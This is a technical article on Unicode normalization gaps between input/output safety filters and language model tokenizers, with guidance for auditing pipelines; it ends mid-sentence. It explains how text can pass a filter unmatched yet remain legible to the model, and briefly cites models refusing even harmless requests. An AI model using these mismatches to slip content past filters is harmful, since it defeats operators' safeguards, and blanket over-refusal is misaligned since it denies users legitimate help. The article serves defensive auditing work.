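# Unicode normalization gaps between safety filters and language model tokenizers

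## Why a filter and a language model can read different text

Companies that offer language models usually add filters that check what a user types before the model gets it, or what the model writes before the user gets it, and block whatever breaks the rules. These filters depend on working with the same text as the model, and quite often they don't. A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. The same visible word can be stored as several different sequences, and two programs can treat those sequences differently. A forbidden word may therefore pass the filter unrecognized and still be legible to the model.

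The numbers come from Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software uses for text. Unicode has to cover every modern writing system and stay compatible with decades of older encodings, so it often allows more than one correct way to write the same thing. This can lead a filter and a language model to read different text.

### Characters, code points, bytes and glyphs

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point. People write code points in hexadecimal after "U+", so the letter a is U+0061. Code points range from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, a little over 1.1 million values, though not every value has a character.

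The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that lays out its design, distinguishes characters from glyphs, the shapes that a font draws on the screen. Characters and glyphs don't always match one to one. A font can draw the two characters f and i as one joined shape, and the Cyrillic letter п customarily has one italic shape in Russia and another in Serbia. The standard also gives letters of different scripts different code points even when they look alike, so Latin a (U+0061) and Cyrillic а (U+0430) are two characters, though readers can't tell them apart in most fonts.

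To store or send text, a program encodes code points as bytes. The usual encoding on the web is UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for an é, and three or four for characters with higher code points. Programs compare text by its code points or bytes, not by the glyphs people see.

### The word "café", twice

Most keyboards produce the é in "café" as a single character, U+00E9, so the word has four code points. The first three letters take one byte each and the é takes two, for a total of five bytes.

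Unicode also allows a plain e followed by U+0301, a combining acute accent that attaches to the letter before it. The word then has five code points and takes up six bytes, two of them for the accent.

| Spelling | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 |
| Long | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls such sequences canonically equivalent and says software should always display them with the same appearance. An exact comparison still treats these two as different words, because the first three code points match but the fourth is U+00E9 in one and U+0065 in the other. The W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, describes this as a routine failure in searching and matching, since users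 expect the texts to match.

Both spellings are legitimate. The Unicode Consortium explains that some older standards encoded an accented letter as a single character, while others encoded it as a letter plus a mark, and Unicode supports both.

Unicode also defines four normalization forms, which are standard rules for rewriting equivalent sequences into one agreed sequence. NFC writes the "é" in "café" as a single code point, while NFD writes it as "e" followed by a combining accent. NFKC and NFKD also convert many styled variants, such as superscripts and circled letters, into plain characters. If two programs apply the same form, the two spellings of "café" become identical byte for byte. But no form converts Cyrillic а to Latin a, or the reverse, because Unicode treats them as different letters.

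### What the model gets

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a list of values, which it takes as input. Two tokenizers can cut the same string differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer might keep whole and another might split into "dog" and "s".

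Hugging Face's *Components*, the documentation for a widely used tokenizer library, describes tokenization in stages. A normalizer can rewrite the text, a pre-tokenizer splits it into rough pieces, and then the main algorithm maps the pieces to numbers. Only the last stage is mandatory, and developers often leave out the normalizer. Of the fourteen well-known tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten apply no Unicode normalization, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2.

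Without normalization, the two Unicode spellings of "café" reach the model as different token IDs. The vocabulary may even hold two separate tokens that both look like "é", and nothing in the tokenizer links them. If the model treats them as the same letter, it does so because both spellings appeared in similar contexts in its training data.

Unusual characters seldom cause a tokenizer error. Many tokenizers can fall back on raw bytes, and a vocabulary that includes all 256 possible byte values can represent any text. The model usually receives an unusual character as a less familiar sequence of tokens, which it may still be able to interpret.

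### What the filter gets

Filters either match specific words and patterns or look for broad categories of content, and one product can contain both kinds. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes how customers of Amazon's cloud service can enter words and phrases for exact matching, write their own patterns for things like account numbers, and use content filters for categories such as hate or violence.

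If a rule's list contains "café" with é as one code point, and the message writes é as "e" plus a combining accent, an exact-match rule finds nothing. Exact matching makes rules brittle but also easy to audit, since anyone can work out in advance what they will miss.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, for instance, is a small language model that labels a string "benign" or "malicious". A classifier may well cope with the long "café" because it has seen it before. But it has its own tokenizer and training history, and either may differ from that of the larger model behind it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of how faults travel between the parts of language model systems, therefore recommends tests that keep the safety and production tokenizers aligned in how they handle Unicode.

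### Four ways the texts come apart

The normalization gap is the difference that inconsistent Unicode handling creates between the text the filter evaluates and the text the model receives. Its effect depends on which side normalizes. Suppose the filter's list contains the short form of "café" and a message arrives with the long form.

| Who normalizes | Text the filter evaluates | Text the model receives | Does the list match? |
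|---|---|---|---|
| Only the filter, with NFC | café, 4 code points | café, 5 code points | Yes |
| Only the tokenizer, with NFC | café, 5 code points | café, 4 code points | No |
| Both: the filter with NFC, the tokenizer by removing accents | café, 4 code points | cafe, 4 code points | Yes, but the model gets a different string |
| Neither | café, 5 code points | café, 5 code points | No |

Normalizing only the filter's copy of a text helps the filter catch listed words. OpenAI's *Contains PII*, a check for personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses, applies NFKC and strips zero-width characters (which take up no space on the screen) before running its patterns. But the filter is then checking text that nobody sent. NFKC turns 10² into 102, for instance, so a filter could pass or block a number that the model never gets. Worse, if a filter strips characters from its own copy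 and then forwards the original, the model receives material that the filter removed before checking. *Canonicalize Input Before Validating*, a page in OpenSSF's secure-coding guide, gives the standard advice in its title. The advice is sound, but it closes the gap only if the model also receives the cleaned version.

The worst arrangement for a defender is one where only the tokenizer normalizes. If a filter's list contains the short spelling of a word, with each accented letter stored as one character, the filter won't match the long spelling, which stores letter and accent separately. The tokenizer of Qwen 3, which applies NFC, would then convert the long spelling into the short one on the list before the model processes it. The K forms, NFKC and NFKD, change far more characters. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on English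 questions in styled Unicode letters. On average the models lost 53 percent of their accuracy, but the model with the tokenizer of XGLM, the only one to use NFKC, lost 11 percent. This normalization helps users who paste in styled text, but if the filter doesn't normalize too, it also restores banned words that the filter missed.

A filter and a tokenizer may both normalize text and still produce different results. If the filter uses NFC and the tokenizer uses NFKC, they treat "café" the same way but differ on the single character ﬁ, which Unicode keeps from older encodings. NFC leaves that character alone, so the filter checks "ﬁle" as three characters, which don't match a list entry spelled with ordinary letters, while the model receives the usual four letters. A different mismatch occurs if only the tokenizer removes accents, because the filter then evaluates "résumé" while the model receives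 "resume". An auditor who checks only whether each component normalizes could easily miss these mismatches.

In the remaining case, neither side normalizes, and the filter and the model receive identical code points. They differ only in what they can do with the text, so "gap" is a slightly loose term here. An exact match fails on the long "café", but the model has learned to read it. Models pick up much of this tolerance from messy training data. In the *TokSuite* tests, small models of about a billion parameters lost only 15 percent of their accuracy in English when the text contained a mixture of typing errors, scanning errors, odd spacing and look-alike letters. This case is hard to eliminate because no normalization form merges look-alike letters, so they would remain even if both sides normalized.

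### When a gap becomes a bypass

Most gaps do no damage. A bypass needs two conditions together: the filter misses the content, and the model still understands it.

Take away the first condition and the filter catches the message, which goes no further. How well the model would have read it no longer matters. Take away the second and the message gets through, but as noise. The model may answer with confusion, or guess at some other question, yet it cannot act on a request that it could not make out. Either way the defender has what the filter was there to secure, which is that forbidden content does not reach the model in usable form. (Users may be less content. A filter that blocks ordinary text because of an accent has produced a false positive, and a model that cannot read a customer's spelling is a poor product.)

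The second condition fails in practice, and not rarely. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) ran 2,100 prompts through five open-weight models and found that some altered forms left comprehension largely intact while others made it collapse. A refusal alone does not show whether the model understood the prompt. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, in two encodings they could not decode at all.

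It would be a mistake to rely on the model being unable to read text that the filter misses. The defender controls the filter, but whether the model can read the text depends on what it learned, which changes whenever somebody swaps in a newer model. The new model may be able to read text that the old one couldn't, even though the filter hasn't changed, and the defender gets no warning. The model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter if it has been trained to do so, but the protection then comes from the model rather than the filter.

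When a filter checks what a model writes for a person or another program, the bytes themselves can be faulty. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) shows that a model with a byte-level tokenizer can always produce byte sequences that are not valid UTF-8. It repeats the Unicode standard's warning against silently dropping these sequences, because the text on either side then joins and can take on a new meaning. If the filter drops the invalid bytes and the receiving program replaces them with a placeholder, the two end up with different text.

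### The same fault in older systems

The Unicode Consortium described the general fault in 2010, in its Technical Report 36, and called it the gatekeeper problem. A gatekeeper checks incoming data, and later components assume that the data is safe. In the report's example, the gatekeeper looks for the sensitive word "delete" only in lower case. "DELETE" passes the check, and a later component then converts it to "delete". Circled letters can get through in the same way if a later component applies NFKC, which converts them to ordinary letters.

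The report also shows that the direction of a mismatch matters. If a user registry compares names exactly but an access control system normalizes them first, legitimate users are sometimes denied access, which is a nuisance. But a new user can also register a name that doesn't match any in the registry but matches another user's after normalization, and so receive that user's access rights.

Domain names and source code ran into this problem early because a person checks the text and a machine acts on it. A person reading a web address sees glyphs, while the network looks up code points. Similarly, a reviewer approves a program as it appears on screen, but the compiler processes the underlying characters. Much of this problem could not arise while both fields used only ASCII, the 128 basic characters of English-language computing, because no normalization form changes ASCII text and ASCII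 has no second alphabet to confuse with the first. Supporting the world's other scripts introduced look-alike characters, and mistaking one string for another could have serious consequences, such as sending a password to a stranger because of one wrong letter in an address.

Those fields could address the problem by restricting what they accept, which a chat service mostly cannot do. The Unicode Consortium advises domain registries to publish which characters they permit and how they treat confusable names, and a registry can reject a name that breaks its rules. A filter in front of a language model has to let people write in their own languages. Hindi needs combining marks, and the W3C notes that the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ by a single invisible character.

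## Finding every place where text is changed

A team that can't restrict what people write needs to know what its own software does to the text. The last section described four arrangements in which only the filter and the tokenizer touch a message. In a real product, several other programs handle the message first, and any of them can change a character. The first step in building or auditing a pipeline is therefore to list every program between the sender and the model, along with the code points that enter and leave each one.

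### From the sender to the model

| Stop | What may happen to the text | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Input form | The browser rewrites line breaks when it submits an ordinary form, and a script on the page may trim spaces | The characters typed and the characters in the request |
| Document extraction | A PDF reader may return "fi" as the single character ﬁ, and an email program converts older encodings to Unicode | The source file and the extracted text |
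| Gateway (the server that receives requests and passes them on) | A rule may inspect the raw request, where JSON can spell é as an escape code | Whether the rule runs before or after decoding |
| Filter | The filter may clean its own copy | The text it evaluates and the text it forwards |
| Prompt template | The template adds instructions and markers and may trim spaces | The complete prompt |
| API | The server decodes the request and may cut long text short | Whatever the provider publishes |
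| Tokenizer | A normalizer may rewrite the text before the tokenizer splits it | The normalizer's output and the token IDs |

The record has to show code points, such as U+0065 U+0301 for an "e" followed by a combining acute accent. The two spellings of "café" look identical in a log viewer, and pasting one into a spreadsheet or bug report may change its code points. Made-up test messages work better than real traffic because the team knows what went in and doesn't have to store anything a customer wrote.

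A typed message usually goes through every step, including the filter, but a web page or email that the model fetches mid-conversation may enter after the filter. The model's reply takes a separate path. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes Meta's classifier as a check on prompts only, so a product that relies on it needs another check for the model's output.

The prompt template is easy to overlook because it mostly adds text. Before tokenization, it puts markers around each message to show a chat model whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes this step in the company's widely used library for running open models. According to Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, the company's own library, mistral-common, turns a chat request directly into token IDs, while Transformers builds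 a single string first. With mistral-common, an auditor therefore has no complete string to log and must decode the IDs instead. A space added at this step can also change the IDs. In hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, two programs gave different IDs for the same conversation because one put a space after the marker that opens the sequence, which turned the following bracket into a different token.

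### What a normalizer can do

Hugging Face stores a tokenizer's settings in a file named tokenizer.json, which has a field for the normalizer. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* lists thirteen types of normalizer. Four are the Unicode normalization forms, and most of the others make changes that none of those forms make. A developer can chain several normalizers.

Nmt, named after Google's neural machine translation system, cleans up control characters and spacing. According to the source code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, it deletes 30 control characters and replaces 15 other characters, including tabs, line breaks and several zero-width characters, with ordinary spaces. A poem or a computer program therefore becomes one long line. Nmt can also clash with a filter that deletes zero-width characters. For example, the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ by one zero-width character.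 The filter turns "bodies" into "alone", while Nmt puts a space in the middle of "bodies" and splits it in two.

Documentation of these rules is not always reliable. Hugging Face's example for Nmt shows the null character, U+0000, turning into a space. In the source code, the list of deletions starts at U+0001 and the list of replacements doesn't include U+0000 either, so the character passes through unchanged. Running the normalizer on a test string takes a few seconds and shows what it does.

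BertNormalizer reproduces the clean-up that Google built for BERT, a 2018 language model whose descendants still serve as small, cheap classifiers. It has four switches:

- clean_text removes control characters and turns every kind of whitespace into a plain space.
- handle_chinese_chars puts spaces around Chinese characters.
- lowercase converts capitals.
- strip_accents removes accents.

The first three are on by default. The accent switch has no default of its own and follows the lowercase switch unless someone sets it. A settings file with no value for accents may therefore belong to a tokenizer that removes them all. The switch also affects more than accents. It removes combining marks, which Hindi spelling depends on, so the word हिन्दी ("Hindi") becomes हिनदी.

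The Precompiled type is the hardest to audit. It contains a character map that Hugging Face's software takes from SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library. SentencePiece's default rules combine NFKC with the Nmt clean-up, but whoever trains a tokenizer can choose others, and the settings file contains only an encoded block of data. The file *llama-vocab.cpp* in llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, documents how that block works. The block holds a compressed search table followed by a list of replacement strings, and the software looks up each stretch of input in the table and writes out the replacement. Because nobody can read such a map by eye, an auditor has to run test strings through it and check the output.

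A tokenizer can have a filled-in normalizer field and still not normalize Unicode. Google's Gemma 3 has a Replace normalizer, which swaps spaces for a visible marker character and leaves accents and ligatures unchanged. A tokenizer with an empty field may still change the text, because Hugging Face also allows the pre-tokenizer to modify the string.

### Tokenizers that work on bytes

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary by starting from small units and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. In the byte-level version, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-2, the starting units are the 256 byte values, whereas starting from Unicode characters would require more than 130,000 units. Since bytes can represent any input, byte-level BPE doesn't need an "unknown" token, and there is no technical reason to clean the text first.

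The vocabulary files of these tokenizers can look broken because they show each byte as a visible character. The single-character é, whose bytes are C3 A9, appears as Ã©, and "e" plus a combining accent appears as eÌģ. The decoder turns these characters back into the original bytes. Hugging Face's list of normalizers includes ByteLevel, which makes this substitution without losing information.

Other tokenizers do lose information. In llama.cpp's version of the BERT tokenizer, if some part of a word matches nothing in the vocabulary, the program discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. Its version of Unigram, another SentencePiece algorithm, merges a run of unknown characters into one unknown token. A classifier with such a tokenizer receives only a marker that something was there, while a byte-level model behind it receives every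 byte. An auditor can estimate how much this matters by counting unknown tokens in ordinary text from each language the product supports.

Before merging begins, the tokenizer also uses a pattern to split the text into pieces, and no token can span two pieces. In llama.cpp, the patterns for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 handle accents differently. Llama 3's pattern counts letters as part of a word but not combining marks, so when "café" is written with a separate combining accent, it splits the word between the e and the accent. Qwen3.5's pattern counts both and keeps the word whole.

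### What developers have published

A model's name isn't enough to identify its tokenizer. The original tokenizer for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss belongs to tiktoken, OpenAI's own library, and the tokenizer.json that people download is a conversion of it, according to *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b / tokenizer.json* lists that file at 27.9 MB, with a SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint of the contents) that starts 0614fe83. Another user's re-upload on Hugging Face, *gpt-oss-01 / tokenizer.json*, has the same listed size but a hash that starts d54615cb, so the contents differ. The difference may be trivial, but the inventory should record the hash so that somebody checks.

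The table below covers several open-weight models and three classifiers for detecting attempts to manipulate a model. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* quotes the settings for Mistral Small 3.1. For the classifiers, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* gives the model type and version, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes both sizes of the newer release.

| Model or classifier | Tokenizer | Change to the text before splitting | Source and version |
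|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BPE | None | Hugging Face, Transformers v5, December 2025 |
| Gemma 3 270M | BPE, falls back on bytes | Spaces become a marker character | Hugging Face, December 2025 |
| Gemma 4 | BPE, falls back on bytes | Spaces become a marker character | llama.cpp, copy of May 2026 |
| Qwen 3 | Byte-level BPE | NFC | Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Byte-level BPE | None (tiktoken has no such step) | Hugging Face, commit f81fef1 |
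| Mistral Small 3.1 | Byte-level BPE | None listed | Mistral AI, tokenizer version 11 |
| Prompt Guard 86M | SentencePiece (DeBERTa-v2) | Depends on its character map | Meta, commit 1209add, November 2025 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Modified version of mDeBERTa's | Meta gives the aim: resisting broken-up words and added spaces | Meta, version 2 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | Modified version of DeBERTa-xsmall's | Same aim | Meta, version 2 |

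Meta offers Prompt Guard 2 for use with its Llama models, but the classifier and the model may well process different text. Llama's tokenizer doesn't change its input. Prompt Guard 2 belongs to the DeBERTa family, which uses SentencePiece, so unless Meta's modification removed the character map, the classifier evaluates normalized text while the model gets the original. This is harmless for "café", but if the map follows SentencePiece's defaults, the classifier receives 10² as 102 and the model doesn't. Classifiers made by retraining a chat model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, generally keep that model's tokenizer, so they avoid this mismatch when they guard a model from the same generation.

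The inventory will be incomplete for models that customers can reach only through an API. OpenAI publishes tiktoken with the vocabularies of several GPT models, but a vocabulary doesn't show what the server does to a message before tokenizing it. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer of its current Claude models. The inventory should list these gaps as "not published", with the date of the check.

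Many APIs report how many tokens a message used, which offers a little evidence. If the two spellings of "café" produce different counts, nothing merged them before the count. Equal counts are inconclusive, since different spellings can take the same number of tokens.

### One tokenizer in several programs

Developers often test a model with one program and deploy it with another. The two programs may produce different tokens even when both load nominally the same tokenizer, sometimes because one program skips a step. Qwen 3's own tokenizer applies NFC, but the May 2026 copy of llama.cpp has no NFC step for BPE tokenizers. The long "café" would therefore reach the model as four code points with Qwen's own tokenizer and as five with llama.cpp.

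That copy of llama.cpp also converts all text for BERT-type tokenizers to lower case, whereas Hugging Face makes this optional. A classifier that relies on capitals would lose them. A later llama.cpp release, *vocab : refactor normalizer flags into options struct, add strip_accents*, groups the normalizer switches together and adds one for accents. Any finding about such a program therefore needs a version number.

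Two versions of the same tokenizer can also split text differently. Mistral found that the Hugging Face version of its Mistral Small 3.1 tokenizer contained the wrong splitting pattern. Given the word "The" in single quotation marks, mistral-common produced three tokens, one for the word and one for each mark. The Hugging Face version produced four, because its pattern allowed for contractions like the 't in "don't", including capitalized ones, and so separated the T from "he". Mistral said the error affected under 1 percent of tokens. Anyone who fine-tuned the model with the faulty version also trained it on the wrong splits. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* names mistral-common as the reference, so its output can be used to check other versions.

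Two tokenizers for the same model can split text differently, even within one library. Transformers used to include a "slow" Python tokenizer and a "fast" Rust one for each model. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user found that the slow tokenizer for Mistral Nemo split a string into eleven tokens where the fast one produced four, because the slow one still used an old pattern. Hugging Face acknowledged that such discrepancies had led to subtle bugs, and version 5 moved to a single file per model. That should help, but upgrading the library can change a filter's input even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

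Tokenizers ported to other programming languages can handle text differently. A Swift program crashed on Google's Gemma because the vocabulary contains two entries that look like "#", one with an invisible character attached. According to *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*, the program apparently treated the two as equal when it read the file, and lost one. Cuenca (2026), in *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte*, announced a release of Hugging Face's Swift library that matches the reference implementation on difficult cases such as Korean syllables and emoji.

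In *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, Microsoft's tokenizer library for .NET sensibly stops with an error when the settings call for an unsupported type of normalizer, rather than silently producing wrong tokens. The same file's version of StripAccents separates letters from their accents before removing the accents. Hugging Face advises developers to add that separation as a separate step, so a settings file that omits it can give different results in the two libraries.

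Matching a reference implementation exactly can mean copying its mistakes. One range in llama.cpp's list of Chinese characters starts 256 code points too late, and according to a comment in the code, Hugging Face's version starts there too.

Updating a program doesn't always update its tokenizer. When llama.cpp's developers fixed how it handled Gemma's HTML tags and repeated spaces, users had to convert their model files again to get the fix. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, ships with ready-made normalization tables, which its developers must regenerate when SentencePiece changes. An inventory should record each model file's conversion date and the program that loads it.

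### Comparing the filter with the model

The comparison takes an afternoon and a handful of harmless strings. If two programs run the same tokenizer, their token IDs must match exactly. In *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, Rocketknight1 offered a short script that makes this comparison on a six-message chat with lines like "Hello" and "How are you?". Such a chat can expose differences in the prompt template but not in normalization, because it is plain English. The test set therefore needs accents, ligatures and other scripts.

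A filter and a model usually have different vocabularies, so their token IDs differ even when they read the same text. The auditor should therefore compare the text after each normalizer has run, code point by code point. The normalize_str function in Hugging Face's library returns this normalized text. The table shows what four common normalizers do to six strings when each runs alone with its default settings.

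| Test string | NFC | NFKC | Nmt | BertNormalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| café, long spelling | café, 4 code points | café, 4 code points | Unchanged | cafe |
| ﬁle, with the single character ﬁ | Unchanged | file | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 10² | Unchanged | 102 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Résumé, short spelling | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | resume |
| हिन्दी | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | हिनदी |
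| "red" and "blue" with a tab between them | Unchanged | Unchanged | The tab becomes a space | The tab becomes a space |

An auditor runs the same strings through the filter and the model's tokenizer and marks each string where the results differ. If the filter changes "ﬁle" to "file" and the tokenizer doesn't, the filter applies a K form or a similar mapping that the tokenizer lacks. The pattern of results across the strings often shows which normalizer is in use, even when the settings file stores it only as a character map.

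The token splits are also worth checking. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) introduces Tiktokenizer, a web page that colours each token as the user types and can make spaces visible. Someone who doesn't program can use it for a quick check, but it can't show what the production system runs.

A quick way to check for changes is to turn text into tokens, turn the tokens back into text, and compare the result with the input. This works well for byte-level tokenizers, but a difference may come from the conversion back to text. For some models, llama.cpp removes the space before a question mark or a comma when it turns tokens into text, so the result differs from the input even though the model received the space.

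A filter that normalizes text should record how the result maps to what the user sent. Hugging Face's library records which part of the original each normalized character came from. In one of the library's tests, the character ﬁ becomes the letters f and i, and both map to the same three bytes of the original. With such a record, a filter that finds a match in normalized text can show a human reviewer the characters the user sent.

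## Choosing a normalization form and the order of steps

An inventory may well show that the filter applies one normalization form, the tokenizer another, and the document reader none. The team then has to choose a form, when to apply it, and which version of the text to send to the model. Choosing a form involves a trade-off, because the forms that help a filter most also do the most damage to the original text.

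### Two kinds of equivalence

The four forms rest on two definitions of "the same text". Canonical equivalence, the stricter definition, links the two spellings of "café". The Unicode Consortium also gives less familiar examples. If a letter has one dot above and one below, the dots can be stored in either order. A Korean syllable can be a single character or a sequence of its component letters. A few symbols duplicate letters. For example, the ohm sign is canonically equivalent to the Greek capital omega.

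Compatibility equivalence is looser and allows differences in appearance or behaviour. It treats ² as equivalent to 2, ¼ to the sequence 1⁄4, the no-break space to the ordinary space, and the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting to ordinary letters. Whether these differences matter depends on the text. Full-width letters in a company's name are usually a matter of layout, but replacing a superscript in a formula with an ordinary digit changes the number.

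### How the four forms work

A normalizer first splits characters into parts, using mappings that Unicode publishes. It repeats this until nothing can be split further, since some parts can themselves be split. NFC and NFD use only the canonical mappings, while NFKC and NFKD also use the compatibility mappings (the K stands for "compatibility" because C already stands for "composition").

Next, the normalizer sorts the combining marks that follow each letter. Every mark has a number called its combining class, and lower numbers go first. NFD and NFKD end here, while NFC and NFKC then join letters and marks into single characters wherever the rules allow it.

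Suppose a text contains Ḋ, a D with a dot above, followed by a separate dot below. The normalizer splits this into D, dot above and dot below, then sorts the marks so that the dot below comes first. NFC then joins the D to the dot below, which gives Ḍ followed by a separate dot above. The letter should look the same, but both of its code points have changed.

| Text | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
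| é (U+00E9) | Unchanged | e and a combining accent | Unchanged | e and a combining accent |
| Angstrom sign (U+212B) | Å (U+00C5) | A and a combining ring | Å (U+00C5) | A and a combining ring |
| ﬁ, one character (U+FB01) | Unchanged | Unchanged | fi | fi |
| Ａ, full-width (U+FF21) | Unchanged | Unchanged | A | A |
| ² (U+00B2) | Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 | 2 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

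NFKC's composition step uses only canonical mappings, so it never turns "fi" back into the single ligature character "ﬁ". All four normalization forms leave capitals, most invisible characters and the Cyrillic "а" unchanged.

NFC, the composed form, still leaves some letters decomposed. The Devanagari letter क़ has its own code point, U+0958, but Unicode excludes it from composition, so even NFC represents it as a letter plus a dot. No normalized text contains U+0958. If a filter's list contains a Hindi word saved with that character, and the filter normalizes messages but not the list, the entry will never match. The list has to go through the same normalizer as the messages.

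NFC is a sensible default for text that people and models will read. It keeps every compatibility distinction, and most accented text is already in NFC. The Unicode Consortium notes that the W3C recommends NFC for all web content. The Consortium also warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. It compares them to converting everything to upper or lower case, which helps a program identify the core meaning but isn't always appropriate. A filter needs that core meaning, so it can apply NFKC or NFKD to its own copy of the message, but that copy shouldn't automatically replace the original.

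### What a pipeline can rely on

Applying several normalization forms in sequence has the same effect as applying a single form. That form is a K form (NFKC or NFKD) if any step used one, and it is composed if the last step composes. An auditor can therefore work out the result without running the pipeline. If a filter forwards NFC text to a tokenizer that applies NFKC, the model gets the same text that NFKC alone would have produced. If the filter forwards NFKC text to a tokenizer that applies NFC, the model also gets NFKC text, and no later step can restore the superscripts that NFKC replaced with plain characters.

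Joining normalized strings can produce text that isn't normalized. If one string ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each is in NFC separately, but the joined text isn't, because NFC would write the pair as â. NFD has a similar problem, since marks on either side of the join may need sorting. Prompt templates often join strings, and so do programs that receive a model's reply in small pieces.

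Normalizing again after joining fixes this. The Unicode Consortium explains that a program can limit the work to the characters around each join. It starts at the last character before the join that the form would never change, regardless of its neighbors, and stops at the first such character after the join. A filter on streamed output can do much the same by holding back the last few characters until the next piece arrives. Limiting the work also helps with a K form, because normalizing the whole prompt would rewrite the developer's instructions and break any template marker that contains a full-width character.

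Cutting a normalized string is simpler, because every part of it is also normalized. But a length limit can still separate the "e" from its accent in a decomposed "café", leaving "cafe".

Since version 4.1, the Unicode Consortium has also guaranteed that normalization results stay the same between versions for any text whose characters exist in both. But a program has no mappings for characters newer than its tables, so it leaves them unchanged, while a more up-to-date program may convert them. Two components that both apply NFKC can therefore disagree, so the inventory should list the Unicode version each one uses.

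Speed is rarely a reason to skip normalization. Using Unicode's data, a program can scan a string to check whether it is already in a given form. The result is "yes", "no" or "maybe", and only the "maybe" strings need a closer look. The Consortium also promises that NFC will not make any string grow to more than three times its original length.

### Case folding

All four normalization forms leave "Café" and "café" different, so filters usually also fold case, which means mapping upper- and lower-case versions of a word to the same string. Folding resembles lowercasing, but a 2013 tutorial from Aoyama Gakuin University describes it as more aggressive and recommends it for searching.

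Lowercasing turns the German word "Straße" ("street") into "straße" and "STRASSE" into "strasse", which don't match. Case folding also turns ß into "ss", so both become "strasse". Greek has two lowercase forms of sigma, one used only at the ends of words, and folding merges them. Turkish is harder because it pairs I with dotless ı and İ with dotted i. Standard folding pairs I with i, so the Turkish word for "light" becomes "işik" when typed in capitals and "ışık" when typed in lowercase.

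Programmers often treat case folding and lowercasing as the same operation, and even a Unicode standard did. UTS #39, the Unicode Consortium's security standard, contained a sentence recommending case-folded identifiers. *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026) records the decision to delete it, under the heading "UTS39 assumes casefolding means lowercasing". An auditor can test a filter with "Straße" to find out what its "ignore case" setting does.

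Case folding can also undo normalization. For example, the single character ǰ folds to a plain j followed by a combining mark, which NFC would recombine into ǰ. A filter that normalizes and then folds may therefore produce text that is no longer in its chosen form, so it needs to normalize again after folding.

Case folding erases the difference between "US" and "us", or "Polish" and "polish", so a filter should fold only the copy of the text that it checks against a word list. A classifier trained on ordinary text should receive the text with its original capitalization.

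### Normalize first, then check

*CWE-180*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check their input before converting it to its standard form, and so miss anything that becomes forbidden only after conversion. In its example, a program should open files only in a folder called /safe_dir/. The program checks that the requested path starts with that name and then simplifies the path. The request "/safe_dir/../" passes the check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the simplified path is "/", the top of the disk. The corrected program simplifies the path before checking it.

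A text filter makes the same mistake if it applies NFKC only after its word check. MITRE's CWE-181, a related entry in the catalogue, covers programs that check text before filtering characters out of it.

MITRE also advises programs to decode input only once. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the HTML code &amp;eacute; means. The filter checks those eight characters, but if a later program decodes the message again, the model receives "é" instead and the question no longer makes sense. In this case the user only gets a confused answer, but a second decoding can also produce a word that the filter would have blocked.

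Put together, these rules give an order for the whole pipeline:

1. Decode the bytes and any escape codes, once.
2. Convert the text to NFC. This is the version that may go to the model.
3. Make a copy for the checks. Apply NFKC to it, deal with invisible characters, and fold case where a word list needs it.
4. Normalize the copy again, because folding or deleting characters can leave a letter next to a mark that it should join.
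5. Run the checks.
6. Forward the text without further changes.

A tokenizer that applies NFKC breaks the last rule. The team can't always turn NFKC off, because the model was trained on NFKC text, but it can make sure the filter checks the NFKC version of the text.

### Where NFKC and the look-alike table disagree

Many pipelines also use a table of look-alike characters that the Unicode Consortium publishes as confusables.txt. It has about 6,565 entries, among them one that maps the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. A developer might reasonably expect it to agree with NFKC wherever the two overlap, but it doesn't always. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counted the conflicts:

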